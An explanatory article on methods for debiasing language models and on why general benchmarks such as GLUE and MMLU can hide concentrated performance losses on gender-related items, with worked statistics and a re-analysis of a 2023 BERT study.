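# Measuring what debiasing costs a language model: why general benchmarks can miss losses on related topics

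## Debiasing methods and the usual tests of their cost

Debiasing is any change to a language model's training data, weights, activations or prompt that aims to reduce the model's reliance on social stereotypes. A language model assigns probabilities to words in context, and it learns those probabilities from large amounts of human writing, including the stereotypes in it. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) introduces the problem with the sentence "___ is a nurse". The sentence doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, but a gender-biased model gives "she" a higher probability than "he". Someone using the model to draft job adverts would want the two pronouns to be about equally likely. They would not want debiasing to change the model's prediction for "The king laughed because ___", where "he" is correct.

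The word "king" has a gender by definition (factual gender), while "nurse" only suggests one through social association (stereotypical gender). A good debiasing method would change the model's behaviour on "nurse" but not on "king". Checking this takes at least two measurements, one of bias and one of utility, meaning how well the model does the tasks people want it for. Most published work concerns gender, and most of that uses only two categories, female and male.

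### How the methods work

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the training text. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) start from a two-way dictionary of gendered words (he and she, actor and actress, king and queen). For every training example, they add a copy that swaps each gendered word for its partner and keeps the same correct answer. A dataset $D$ of inputs $x$ with answers $y$ becomes $D \cup \{(c(x), y)\}$, where $c$ is the swap. For example, they add a copy of "The doctor ran because he is late" with "she" in place of "he", so the occupation no longer predicts the pronoun. They replace "her" with "him" or "his" according to its part of speech, and they leave a gendered word alone when it refers to a named person, to avoid turning "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth".

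The swap otherwise ignores meaning. As Kaneko and colleagues point out, it turns "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant" and adds the result to the training data. The title of *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that researchers are still refining the method. The effect also depends on how the new sentences are used in training. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried a two-sided version, which trains a model from scratch on originals and copies together, and a one-sided version, which further trains an existing model on the copies alone. The one-sided version shifted the associations further but sometimes overshot, linking professions with the opposite gender to the one in the original data.

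Raising dropout is a debiasing method that needs no word list. Dropout is a standard guard against overfitting that sets a random share of the network's values to zero at each training step, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Webster and colleagues tested it on BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks. BERT has one dropout rate for its attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on the others, and another for its hidden activations. Both are .10 by default. Webster and colleagues trained the public model for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia at higher rates and found the weakest gendered correlations at .15 for attention and .20 for activations. They hypothesize that dropout interrupts the mechanism that reinforces associations between words. If so, it may interrupt useful associations as well as unwanted ones, a concern that Kaneko and colleagues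 raise.

Orthogonal projection works on the vectors with which a model represents words and sentences. Suppose a vector $g$ of length one points in the direction along which "he" sentences and "she" sentences differ. Then

$$x' = x - (x \cdot g)\,g$$

removes from a representation $x$ its component along $g$ and keeps everything at right angles to it. The hard part is finding $g$. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, describe two ways. SentenceDebias collects sentences with gender words, makes a swapped twin of each, and takes the main directions of variation among the resulting vectors. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier used, trains a new classifier on what remains, and so on.

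*Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) presents "context debiasing", which turns the same geometry into a training objective. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) pushes the representations of occupational words towards right angles with the gender vectors, while a second term in the objective keeps the model's representations close to where they were. The method can act on single words or whole sentences, and Kaneko and Bollegala got the best results by applying it to every word in every layer.

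Concept erasure adds a guarantee. The aim, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines it, is to suppress information about a concept in a representation while preserving the rest as far as possible. The guarantee goes by the name of linear guardedness: after the edit, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. LEACE, the method of *LEACE* (2023), achieves this with the smallest expected squared change to the representation. When every text carries a known gender label $Z$, the edit is

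$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z - E[Z]),$$

where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between the representation and the label and $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}$ is the (pseudo-)inverse of the label's own variance. This is a regression. It predicts the representation from the label, subtracts the prediction and puts the overall mean back. With a two-valued label, the effect is to slide the "female" cloud of vectors and the "male" cloud until their centres coincide. The everyday version of LEACE needs labels only for fitting and then runs on unlabelled text. A nonlinear classifier may still recover some gender information from either.

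Neuron ablation disables individual neurons in the network. A researcher first scores each neuron by how much it contributes to the preference for "she" over "he" in sentences like the one about the nurse, then sets the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, or to their average value, whenever the model runs. The method requires knowing where in the network a stereotype is encoded. Bias benchmarks alone do not provide this information, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) notes about StereoSet, one of the most common benchmarks.

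Newer chat models are usually debiased by fine-tuning on bias data. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares several variants, using an opening sentence about a physicist getting ready for work. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to continue with a sentence about a young woman. Direct preference optimisation trains on a pair of continuations, rewarding that one and penalising one about an older white man with glasses. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, takes the difference in weights between the copy and the original as a "bias vector", and subtracts that vector from the original.

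A debiasing prompt leaves the weights untouched. Xu and colleagues test four:

- a warning about a type of bias, placed at the end of the query
- a request that the model recheck its first answer and remove any bias from it
- a request that the model rewrite the question, which then goes to a fresh session
- an instruction to think step by step so as to avoid a biased answer

Prompt-based debiasing and fine-tuning can use the same material. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) presents five interventions from psychology as examples in the prompt, as guided self-revision, and as training data. Self-Debias, an older related method included in the survey by Meade and colleagues, prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, identifies which words that prompt makes likely, and reduces their probabilities when the model writes its actual answer.

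### How researchers score bias

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) had crowdworkers write the items in *StereoSet*, each with three possible completions. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). In a second format, the three options are whole follow-up sentences. In both formats, the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the options.

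Two numbers come out. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. The language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, and the ideal is 100. The second number is there for a good reason. A model that chose at random would get a perfect stereotype score, as Meade and colleagues stress, so a method could look successful merely by damaging the model. Nadeem and colleagues also combine the two:

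$$\text{icat} = \text{lms} \times \frac{\min(\text{ss},\, 100 - \text{ss})}{50}$$

A model with a language modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72. The full set has 16,995 items, of which 2,022 concern gender.

The language modelling score is an easy test of a model's utility. Preferring "soft" to "fish" shows that the model can still tell a sensible completion from a nonsensical one, but it is little evidence of whether the model still predicts "he" after "king".

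BBQ (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead uses 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias and some combinations of them. In one gender item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is "Who is bad at maths?" The ambiguous form gives no further information, so the right answer is "unknown" or one of ten equivalent phrases. The disambiguated form adds that the boy found the class too easy while the girl was afraid of failing, so the right answer is the girl. Other versions swap the two, so that the evidence goes against the stereotype as often as with it. Each item also comes with the reverse question, "Who is good at maths?"

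The bias score starts from the answers that name a person. If $n_b$ of them follow the stereotype, out of $n$ such answers, the score is

$$s = 2\,\frac{n_b}{n} - 1,$$

which runs from −1 (always against the stereotype) through 0 to 1 (always with it). For ambiguous questions Parrish and colleagues multiply this by one minus the accuracy, since a biased answer does more harm the more often it occurs. Suppose a model faces 100 ambiguous questions, answers "unknown" to 60, follows the stereotype on 30 and goes against it on 10. Then $s$ is 0.5, the accuracy is 0.6, and the final score is 0.2.

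The disambiguated half catches models that score well on the ambiguous half by always answering "unknown". In an example from *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model is asked which one was the secretary. A model that always chose "unknown" would look unbiased on the ambiguous version but fail the disambiguated one, where the text reports that the man was taking the notes. Some studies, such as *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), therefore give accuracy on both halves. Others use only the ambiguous questions. Xu and colleagues do this and count both "unknown" and anti-stereotypical answers as bias-free, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

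A good score on either test does not prove that a model is unbiased. Meade and colleagues describe StereoSet and similar tests as having only positive predictive power, meaning that they can detect bias but not establish its absence. Parrish and colleagues give the same warning about BBQ scores near zero.

### How researchers score utility

The oldest check is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. For a text of $N$ words or word pieces it is

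$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. The small GPT-2 model, an early text generator from OpenAI, scores about 30 before debiasing on the tenth of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, that Meade and colleagues used. Fill-in-the-blank models like BERT do not process text from left to right, so researchers compute a pseudo-perplexity by hiding each word in turn and predicting it from the words on both sides. Perplexity and pseudo-perplexity scores cannot be compared with each other.

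For years the main test of broader ability was GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. They chose the tasks for variety of genre, size and difficulty, not for a connection to any social bias, so GLUE is a general benchmark for debiasing purposes.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this string of words a grammatical sentence? | about 1,000 |
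| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | about 1,800 |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | about 1,700 |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | about 391,000 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5? | about 1,400 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | about 20,000 |
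| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to the question? | about 5,400 |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second, yes or no? | about 3,000 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow when this noun replaces the pronoun? | 146 |

To test a debiased model, researchers normally fine-tune it on the training data for each of the nine GLUE tasks, score it on each task, and average the results. The average is unweighted, so WNLI's 146 official test items count as much as QQP's 391,000. Debiasing papers usually report scores on the smaller development sets, because the labels of some test sets are private. Self-Debias cannot be tested by fine-tuning on GLUE, since it changes neither the weights nor the internal representations that fine-tuning builds on. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) still reports results on all nine GLUE tasks.

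GLUE became too easy for large chat models, however. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, observe that the top systems passed human performance on it within a year of its release. Their replacement, MMLU, has 14,079 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 questions in each. The model gets no training on the task and at most a few worked examples in the prompt. Random guessing scores 25%.

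Two narrower tests often accompany it. GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), has 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, most of them for training. IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), has around 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using a keyword three times.

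*Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, October 2026) studies diffusion language models, a fairly new kind of model that fills in a masked stretch of text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. Saito and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, LLaDA, on 10,000 questions from an open-ended version of BBQ. In some runs they added a penalty for treating contrasting group words differently, in its simplest form the gap $|\log p(\text{man}) - \log p(\text{woman})|$. To check for loss of general ability, they tested whether overall accuracy changed significantly on each of three benchmarks: MMLU (14,042 questions), GSM8K (1,319 questions) and IFEval (541 prompts). These 15,902 items were chosen to cover general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, so any that depend on facts about women and men are included only by chance.

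*Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), from the same autumn, follows a similar pattern. It studies pruning (deleting weights to make a model smaller) and reports bias tests alongside perplexity, MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

### The trade-off as a pair of changes

Researchers often speak of a trade-off between bias and utility. Kaneko and Bollegala, for instance, wrote in 2021 of one between an accurate model and an unbiased one. The word is clearer with some notation. Let $B$ be a bias score for which lower is better, such as the distance of the stereotype score from 50, and $U$ a utility score for which higher is better, such as the GLUE average. Measure both before and after debiasing and write down the pair

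$$(\Delta B,\ \Delta U) = (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}},\ U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}).$$

There is a trade-off when the changes in bias and utility are both negative. In a hypothetical example, if the stereotype score falls from 62 to 55 and the GLUE average from 78.0 to 77.8, the pair of changes is (−7, −0.2), and most people would accept that small loss in utility for the reduction in bias.

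Some evaluations combine a utility score and a bias score into a single figure. StereoSet does this with its icat score, and *Debias-SparseGPT* combines one utility score (MMLU) and one bias score into a distance. Models with different trade-offs between utility and bias can then get the same result. For example, a model with a language modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has an icat of 72, and so does a model with scores of 80 and 55, although the second is less biased and worse at language modelling.

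Even when the numbers are kept separate, the choice of test matters, because $\Delta U$ depends on both the model and the benchmark. The same debiased model can show a different loss on a different set of items. Meade and colleagues found that GLUE averages barely changed after debiasing, whereas Kaneko and colleagues returned to GLUE and scored the items with gender words separately.

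## Why an average score can hide a concentrated loss

A benchmark score is an average over items, so it can barely change even when a small group of items gets much worse. Whether this happens after debiasing depends partly on how many of the benchmark's items relate to gender, and that number depends on what counts as related. Looking for gendered words isn't enough, because an item can contain "she" without gender affecting the answer, and gender can determine the answer even when an item has no gendered words.

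### Dilution

Take a test with $n$ items. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the original model gets item $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s'_i$ be the same for the debiased model. Let $R$ be the set of items related to the bias, and $p$ their share of the test. The change in accuracy is the average of $s'_i - s_i$, and the sum splits in two:

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in R}(s'_i - s_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \notin R}(s'_i - s_i).$$

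There are $pn$ related items, so the first sum equals $pn$ times the average change on them. The second equals $(1-p)n$ times the average change on the others. The $n$ cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = p\,\Delta_R + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{rest}}.$$

The change on all items is $p$ times the change on related items plus $(1-p)$ times the change on the rest. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any two models.

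Suppose a benchmark has 14,000 questions, roughly as many as MMLU, and 2% of them (280) are on topics related to the debiasing. The original model gets 196 of the 280 right and the debiased model gets 168, a fall from 70% to 60%. If performance on the other questions doesn't change, the overall score falls by only 0.2 points (28 of 14,000 questions), for example from 70.0 to 69.8. Anyone who saw only the overall scores would reasonably conclude that debiasing did almost no harm.

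GLUE's headline score is an average of nine task scores, each computed over all of that task's items, so a loss on only some of one task's items is diluted twice. If a model loses 10 points on a tenth of one task's items, its score on that task falls by 1 point and its GLUE average by about 0.1.

The score on the rest of the test may also change. If the debiased model gains 0.3 points on the other 13,720 questions, which takes only 41 more correct answers, the total rises by about 0.1 points even though the loss on the related questions is as large as before. With $p$ at 2%, a gain on the rest cancels the loss if it is only one forty-ninth as large in points. Such gains are plausible, since some debiasing methods involve extra training or reduce overfitting.

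Kaneko and colleagues report a case with this pattern. After dropout debiasing, BERT's score on CoLA, the GLUE task about grammatical sentences, rose by 0.42 points overall but fell by 0.14 on items with female words and by 0.21 on items with male words. These falls are too small to establish a real loss. Only 174 CoLA items contain a female word, so one item changes accuracy on that subset by 0.57 points. GLUE also scores CoLA with a correlation coefficient, to which the identity doesn't strictly apply.

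Medical imaging has the same problem, called "hidden stratification". *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) uses the term for data with unrecognised subsets of cases. It reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, and warns that even a score on held-out test data can be falsely reassuring when those subsets are unlabelled. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) proposes searching for the subgroups automatically, because the recorded patient information often doesn't capture them. Debiasing researchers have an easier task because they already know which topic to check.

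### Sampling error and paired tests

A fall of 0.2 points is also hard to tell from chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures by how much. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ right-or-wrong questions it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

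A score of 70% on 14,000 questions has a standard error of 0.39 points, about twice the fall in the example. If we treat the two models' scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.55 points.

The scores aren't independent, because both models answer the same questions. A paired test compares the models question by question, so questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. The standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{p_{\text{disc}}/n}$, where $p_{\text{disc}}$ is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right and $n$ is the number of questions. The comparison is therefore more precise when the models rarely disagree.

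*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that such a test would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

$$\text{MDE} = (1.960 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{n}}.$$

To use it, one needs a realistic value for how often the two models disagree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which would be 0.39 points here. But a debiased model should resemble its original more than two arbitrary models resemble each other, so compressed models, which store the same weights less precisely, may be a better guide. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one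 task. On MMLU tasks the median disagreement was 14%, which gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.9 points on 14,000 questions. In a newer set of compressed models, the median across benchmarks was 4.8%, which gives 0.5 points. To detect a 0.2-point fall reliably, the two models would have to disagree on fewer than about 100 of the 14,000 questions.

The same 28 lost questions are easier to detect when a researcher tests the related items on their own. The table assumes that 14% of answers change over the whole test and 20% change on the related questions. The last row divides the net loss by the square root of the number of changed answers. Values beyond about 2 are unlikely to occur by chance.

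| | All 14,000 questions | The 280 related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before debiasing, wrong after | 994 | 42 |
| Wrong before debiasing, right after | 966 | 14 |
| Net loss | 28 (0.2 points) | 28 (10 points) |
| Net loss ÷ √(changed answers) | 0.6 | 3.7 |

Chance alone would produce a difference of this size about half the time on the whole test, but less than once in a thousand times on the related questions. The smaller test is more informative here because it leaves out 1,904 changed answers unrelated to the loss. It still needs enough related questions, though. With 28 instead of 280, a 10-point loss would be about three questions, too few to distinguish from chance.

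Small test sets are a common problem even in ordinary model comparisons. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that, for several GLUE tasks, most attempted comparisons with the best existing systems used too few test items to detect the differences at issue.

A paired test on the whole benchmark can show that a debiased model got worse overall, but not whether it got much worse on gender questions or slightly worse on everything. Counting the changed answers doesn't locate the loss either. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes "flips" and reports that compressed models often flip 5% or more of answers while their total accuracy moves by 2% or less. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, yet in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a compressed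 model newly missed 34 of the 198 questions in one MMLU subject and newly answered 34 others correctly. A researcher would have to read the 68 questions to find out whether the newly missed ones had anything in common.

Stronger evidence that the total is unchanged does not help either. As Singh stresses, failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence. The proper method is an equivalence test, in which the researcher declares a margin in advance and checks whether the data rule out any larger difference. Singh calculates that a margin of 1 point on MMLU typically requires 8,656 questions, so the full test is big enough. But the debiased model in the example, with its 10-point loss on related questions, would pass about four times in five, because its average score is within 1 point of the original's. If 2% of the questions are related and scores on the rest stay the same, even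 a 50-point loss on the related questions lowers the total by only 1 point.

### Gender words and gender-dependent answers

The identity doesn't specify which items belong in $R$. At the word level, $R$ contains every item with a word from a list of female, male or occupational words ("she", "man", "nurse"). At the content level, it contains every item whose right answer depends on information about gender, whatever its wording. The table below has one item for each combination. The pregnancy item is invented, and the others are example MMLU questions from Hendrycks and colleagues, some shortened.

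| | Answer depends on gender | Answer does not depend on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Listed gender word present | A newborn has a disorder with X-linked recessive transmission. Which statement about males and females in the family is likely true? | A 33-year-old man has low calcium after thyroid surgery. Damage to which blood vessel caused it? |
| No listed gender word | A patient with a positive pregnancy test has sudden pain low on one side. Which diagnosis is the most urgent to rule out? | How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? |

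To answer the question about the newborn, a model must connect the disorder with the fact that males usually have one X chromosome and females two. The thyroid question mentions a man, but the answer would be the same for a woman. The pregnancy question turns on female anatomy, since the urgent possibility is a pregnancy outside the womb, yet a search for "she", "woman" and "female" would not find it. Nor would a search for "he", "man" and "male" find a question about treating prostate cancer in "a 68-year-old patient". (Strictly, these medical questions concern sex, but research on gender bias usually counts them under gender.)

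A word filter takes little effort to run, and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it misses relevant items like the pregnancy question and includes irrelevant ones like the thyroid question. Another MMLU question, about anatomical structures with a common evolutionary origin, contains "the arms of a man", where "man" means human. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, searched CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and found 179 questions with "he", "man" or "his" and 49 with "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". One of them asks what a woman did with some clothes after washing them, which Kraft and colleagues cite as a question in which gender plays no role.

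The proportion of such items can be large. In *DIFAIR*, Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) collected sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, that contained a gendered pronoun or noun, and had annotators judge whether the context determined that word's gender. It did in 984 of the 2,506 sentences they kept (39%). In the rest, nothing other than the word itself determined the gender.

A word filter can therefore dilute a content-level loss too. The identity applies again, with the filtered items as the whole test and the gender-dependent ones among them as $R$. Suppose a filter selects 2,000 of the 14,000 questions and catches 200 of the 280 gender-dependent ones. A 10-point fall on those 200 is 20 questions, or 1 point over the filtered set, and with 14% disagreement the standard error of that difference is 0.8 points. The measured fall is five times as large as it was over the full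 test, but a researcher would still probably report no significant change. The 80 questions the filter missed end up among the "unrelated" items and make those look slightly worse than they should.

A loss on gender-word items still matters. Several debiasing methods act directly on gendered words, so they may damage a model's handling of "she" even where gender is irrelevant to the answer. But a model that gets the laundry question wrong because of the word "woman" has a different fault from one that lacks information about how X-linked disorders are inherited, and a score on gender-word items mixes the two.

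Selecting items by content avoids the mixing but requires judgement. One approach is to swap the gender in an item and ask whether the right answer changes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such swaps in medical cases, for example turning a 66-year-old man with breathing trouble after a hip replacement into a woman and changing nothing else. The accuracy of physicians' recommendations hardly changed, which suggests that most of these cases did not depend on gender. But the swap test can't be applied to a question with no gendered words, and some cases are matters of degree. One of the cases describes a 19-year-old woman with a haemoglobin level of 11. The normal range is higher for men, so this level would be more abnormal in a man, but the diagnosis would be the same.

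A longer word list is a compromise between selecting items by their words and selecting them by their content. Before making their swaps, Gourabathina and colleagues removed every case containing a term from a list of medical words connected with sex or reproduction. The list includes "pregnant" and "prostate", so it would catch the pregnancy question that an ordinary list misses. But it also includes "ultrasound", "period" and "thyroid", so it would wrongly catch the thyroid question. Such errors did little harm in their study because they wanted to exclude gender-dependent cases, and a false alarm only removed a usable case. If a researcher used the same list to select items for measuring a loss, each false alarm would dilute the result.

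Experts or another language model can also do the sorting. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023) had two medical experts verify that the answers to 100 patient descriptions did not depend on sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation. *DiversityMedQA* (2024) used GPT-4 to filter out medical exam questions that were clinically dependent on gender or ethnicity. The team had no medical professionals and acknowledges that some dependent questions may remain. Even trained people disagree. The two annotators in Zakizadeh and colleagues' study gave the same label to 86.6% of sentences, and the researchers discarded the rest.

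### What the argument assumes

The identity is true by definition, but the conclusion that general benchmarks understate the cost of debiasing needs three further premises.

An average can hide a loss only if the loss is concentrated, meaning that $\Delta_R$ is clearly worse than $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$. If debiasing hurts all items equally, the total change is the same as the change on related items. Whether the loss is concentrated is an empirical question, but there is reason to expect it, because models seem to store stereotypes and facts about gender in overlapping places. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) found that disabling the neurons most responsible for stereotypical answers also made two models worse on facts about gender.

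A lower score on gender items doesn't by itself prove that a loss is concentrated, because general damage would lower that score too. For example, Zakizadeh and colleagues found that DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, was much worse than BERT at choosing the correct gender. But it also filled the blank with a gendered word of either kind less often, 58% of the time compared with BERT's 80%. At least part of its apparent loss of gender knowledge may therefore have been a loss of general ability. To show that a loss is concentrated, a study has to test the same model on both related and unrelated items.

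Related items must also be rare in the benchmark. A researcher can check this by counting, but the result depends on whether they count items that contain gender words or items that depend on gender. Items that contain gender words are often common, and most items in every GLUE task contain a word from the male list that Kaneko and colleagues used. Items that depend on gender are probably much rarer in a test that is mostly about mathematics, law and science. Human Sexuality, which covers pregnancy, is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects.

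Finally, users must care about the related items more than their share of the benchmark implies. How much they care is partly a value judgement, since some errors do more harm than others, and partly depends on how they use the model. The identity also applies to a user's own questions. If 60% of the questions at a maternity clinic depend on facts about sex or gender, the 10-point loss that lowered the benchmark score by 0.2 points lowers the model's accuracy there by 6 points. The loss doesn't affect someone who uses the model only to check arithmetic.

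## Standard benchmarks re-scored on items with gender words

The simplest way to look for a concentrated loss is to score the gender-related items in an existing benchmark separately. Kaneko and colleagues did this with GLUE in 2023 and concluded that the usual evaluations underestimate how much debiasing harms performance. They tested only BERT, which dates from 2018, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still relevant, though some of the figures they reported are inconsistent.

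### The 2023 experiment on GLUE

Kaneko and colleagues compared the original BERT-base model with versions debiased by counterfactual data augmentation, higher dropout and context debiasing. They applied each method while fine-tuning the model on all of a GLUE task's training data, then scored the result on the official development set. For each task, each model got one score on all items and separate scores on the items with a female word, a male word and an occupational word. These three groups overlap because a sentence can contain more than one kind of word.

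| Task | All items | With a female word | With a male word | With an occupational word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | 174 (17%) | 722 (69%) | 96 (9%) |
| MNLI | 9,832 | 3,467 (35%) | 8,875 (90%) | 1,415 (14%) |
| MRPC | 408 | 101 (25%) | 391 (96%) | 96 (24%) |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 2,149 (39%) | 5,371 (98%) | 1,066 (20%) |
| QQP | 40,430 | 7,415 (18%) | 29,638 (73%) | 3,331 (8%) |
| RTE | 277 | 113 (41%) | 269 (97%) | 94 (34%) |
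| SST-2 | 872 | 187 (21%) | 691 (79%) | 75 (9%) |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 513 (34%) | 1,277 (85%) | 151 (10%) |
| WNLI | 71 | 27 (38%) | 71 (100%) | 6 (8%) |

The next table gives the debiased model's score minus the original's, in points, for all items and for items with a female word. For CoLA and STS-B, which GLUE scores with correlation coefficients, a point is 0.01 in the coefficient, not a percentage of items.

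| Task | Augmentation: all | Augmentation: female | Dropout: all | Dropout: female | Context: all | Context: female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | −1.36 | −3.42 | +0.42 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.86 |
| MNLI | −0.55 | −0.90 | +0.23 | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.47 |
| MRPC | −0.96 | −1.28 | −0.82 | −1.12 | −0.88 | −1.01 |
| QNLI | −1.13 | −1.42 | −1.01 | −1.11 | +0.25 | −0.19 |
| QQP | −0.21 | −0.69 | +0.53 | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
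| RTE | −1.16 | −1.21 | −1.01 | −1.24 | −0.43 | −0.65 |
| SST-2 | −0.11 | −0.81 | +0.45 | +0.20 | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| STS-B | −1.01 | −1.95 | +0.21 | +0.09 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| WNLI | −2.82 | −3.07 | −2.01 | −2.21 | −1.52 | −1.88 |
| Average | −1.03 | −1.64 | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.30 | −0.63 |

On CoLA, augmentation lowered the score by 1.36 points overall and by 3.42 on items with a female word. On SST-2, context debiasing raised the overall score by 0.22 points but lowered the score on items with a female word by 0.15. In four of the 27 comparisons, including dropout on CoLA, the overall score rose while the female-word score fell.

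The female-word result is worse than the overall result in all 27 comparisons. The occupational result is worse in 25 and the male-word result in 22. Three of the five exceptions for male words are ties on WNLI, where every item contains a male word, so the two scores must be the same. The extra loss on female-word items is usually small, with a median of 0.3 points, and is by far the largest for augmentation on CoLA.

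Kaneko and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to the words each method targets. Context debiasing acts on occupational words, while augmentation swaps only gendered ones. The averages fit this explanation. Context debiasing lost 0.22 points more on items with an occupational word than on all items, while augmentation lost only 0.06 more. Dropout fits less well, because it uses no word list but still lost 0.26 points more on those items. It may weaken gender associations in particular, as Webster and colleagues intended. But items with listed words may also differ from other items in ways unrelated to gender, such as length.

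### Varying the amount of swapped data

If debiasing causes the loss, more debiasing should make it larger. Kaneko and colleagues tested this on the three largest tasks (QQP, MNLI and QNLI) by varying $r$, the share of training items in which they swapped the gender, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On all three tasks, the debiased model fell further behind the original as $r$ rose on items with female, male or occupational words. Over all items, the difference showed no clear trend on QQP and MNLI. On QNLI, the overall score behaved much like the male-word score, and they attribute this to QNLI's larger share of gender-related items.

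The QNLI result was almost inevitable, since 98% of its items are in the male-word group. The MNLI result is harder to reconcile with the item counts, because 90% of its items contain a male word. The other 10% would have to improve by nine times as many points to cancel a loss on the male-word items.

The paper is also unclear about what $r$ means. Its general description of augmentation adds the swapped items to the originals, which is the standard method. For this experiment, it mentions only swapping the gender in a share $r$ of the items, which sounds as if the swapped versions replace the originals. The two readings differ most at $r = 1$, where adding the swapped items would balance the data perfectly but replacing the originals would reverse the imbalance. For example, if "nurse" originally went with "she" nine times out of ten, it would now go with "he" nine times out of ten. Under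 replacement, the data would be balanced at $r = 0.5$.

The experiment adapts a technique from Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki's *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples* (2023). That paper uses $r$ differently, for the male share of the gendered sentences used in fine-tuning, so the model with $r = 0.5$ should be the least biased. They fine-tuned 11 versions of BERT with different values of $r$ and had each fill in the pronoun in sentences like "___ is a writer". At $r = 0.5$ the model gave "he" and "she" about equal probability, and at either end of the range it gave one of them a much higher probability than the other.

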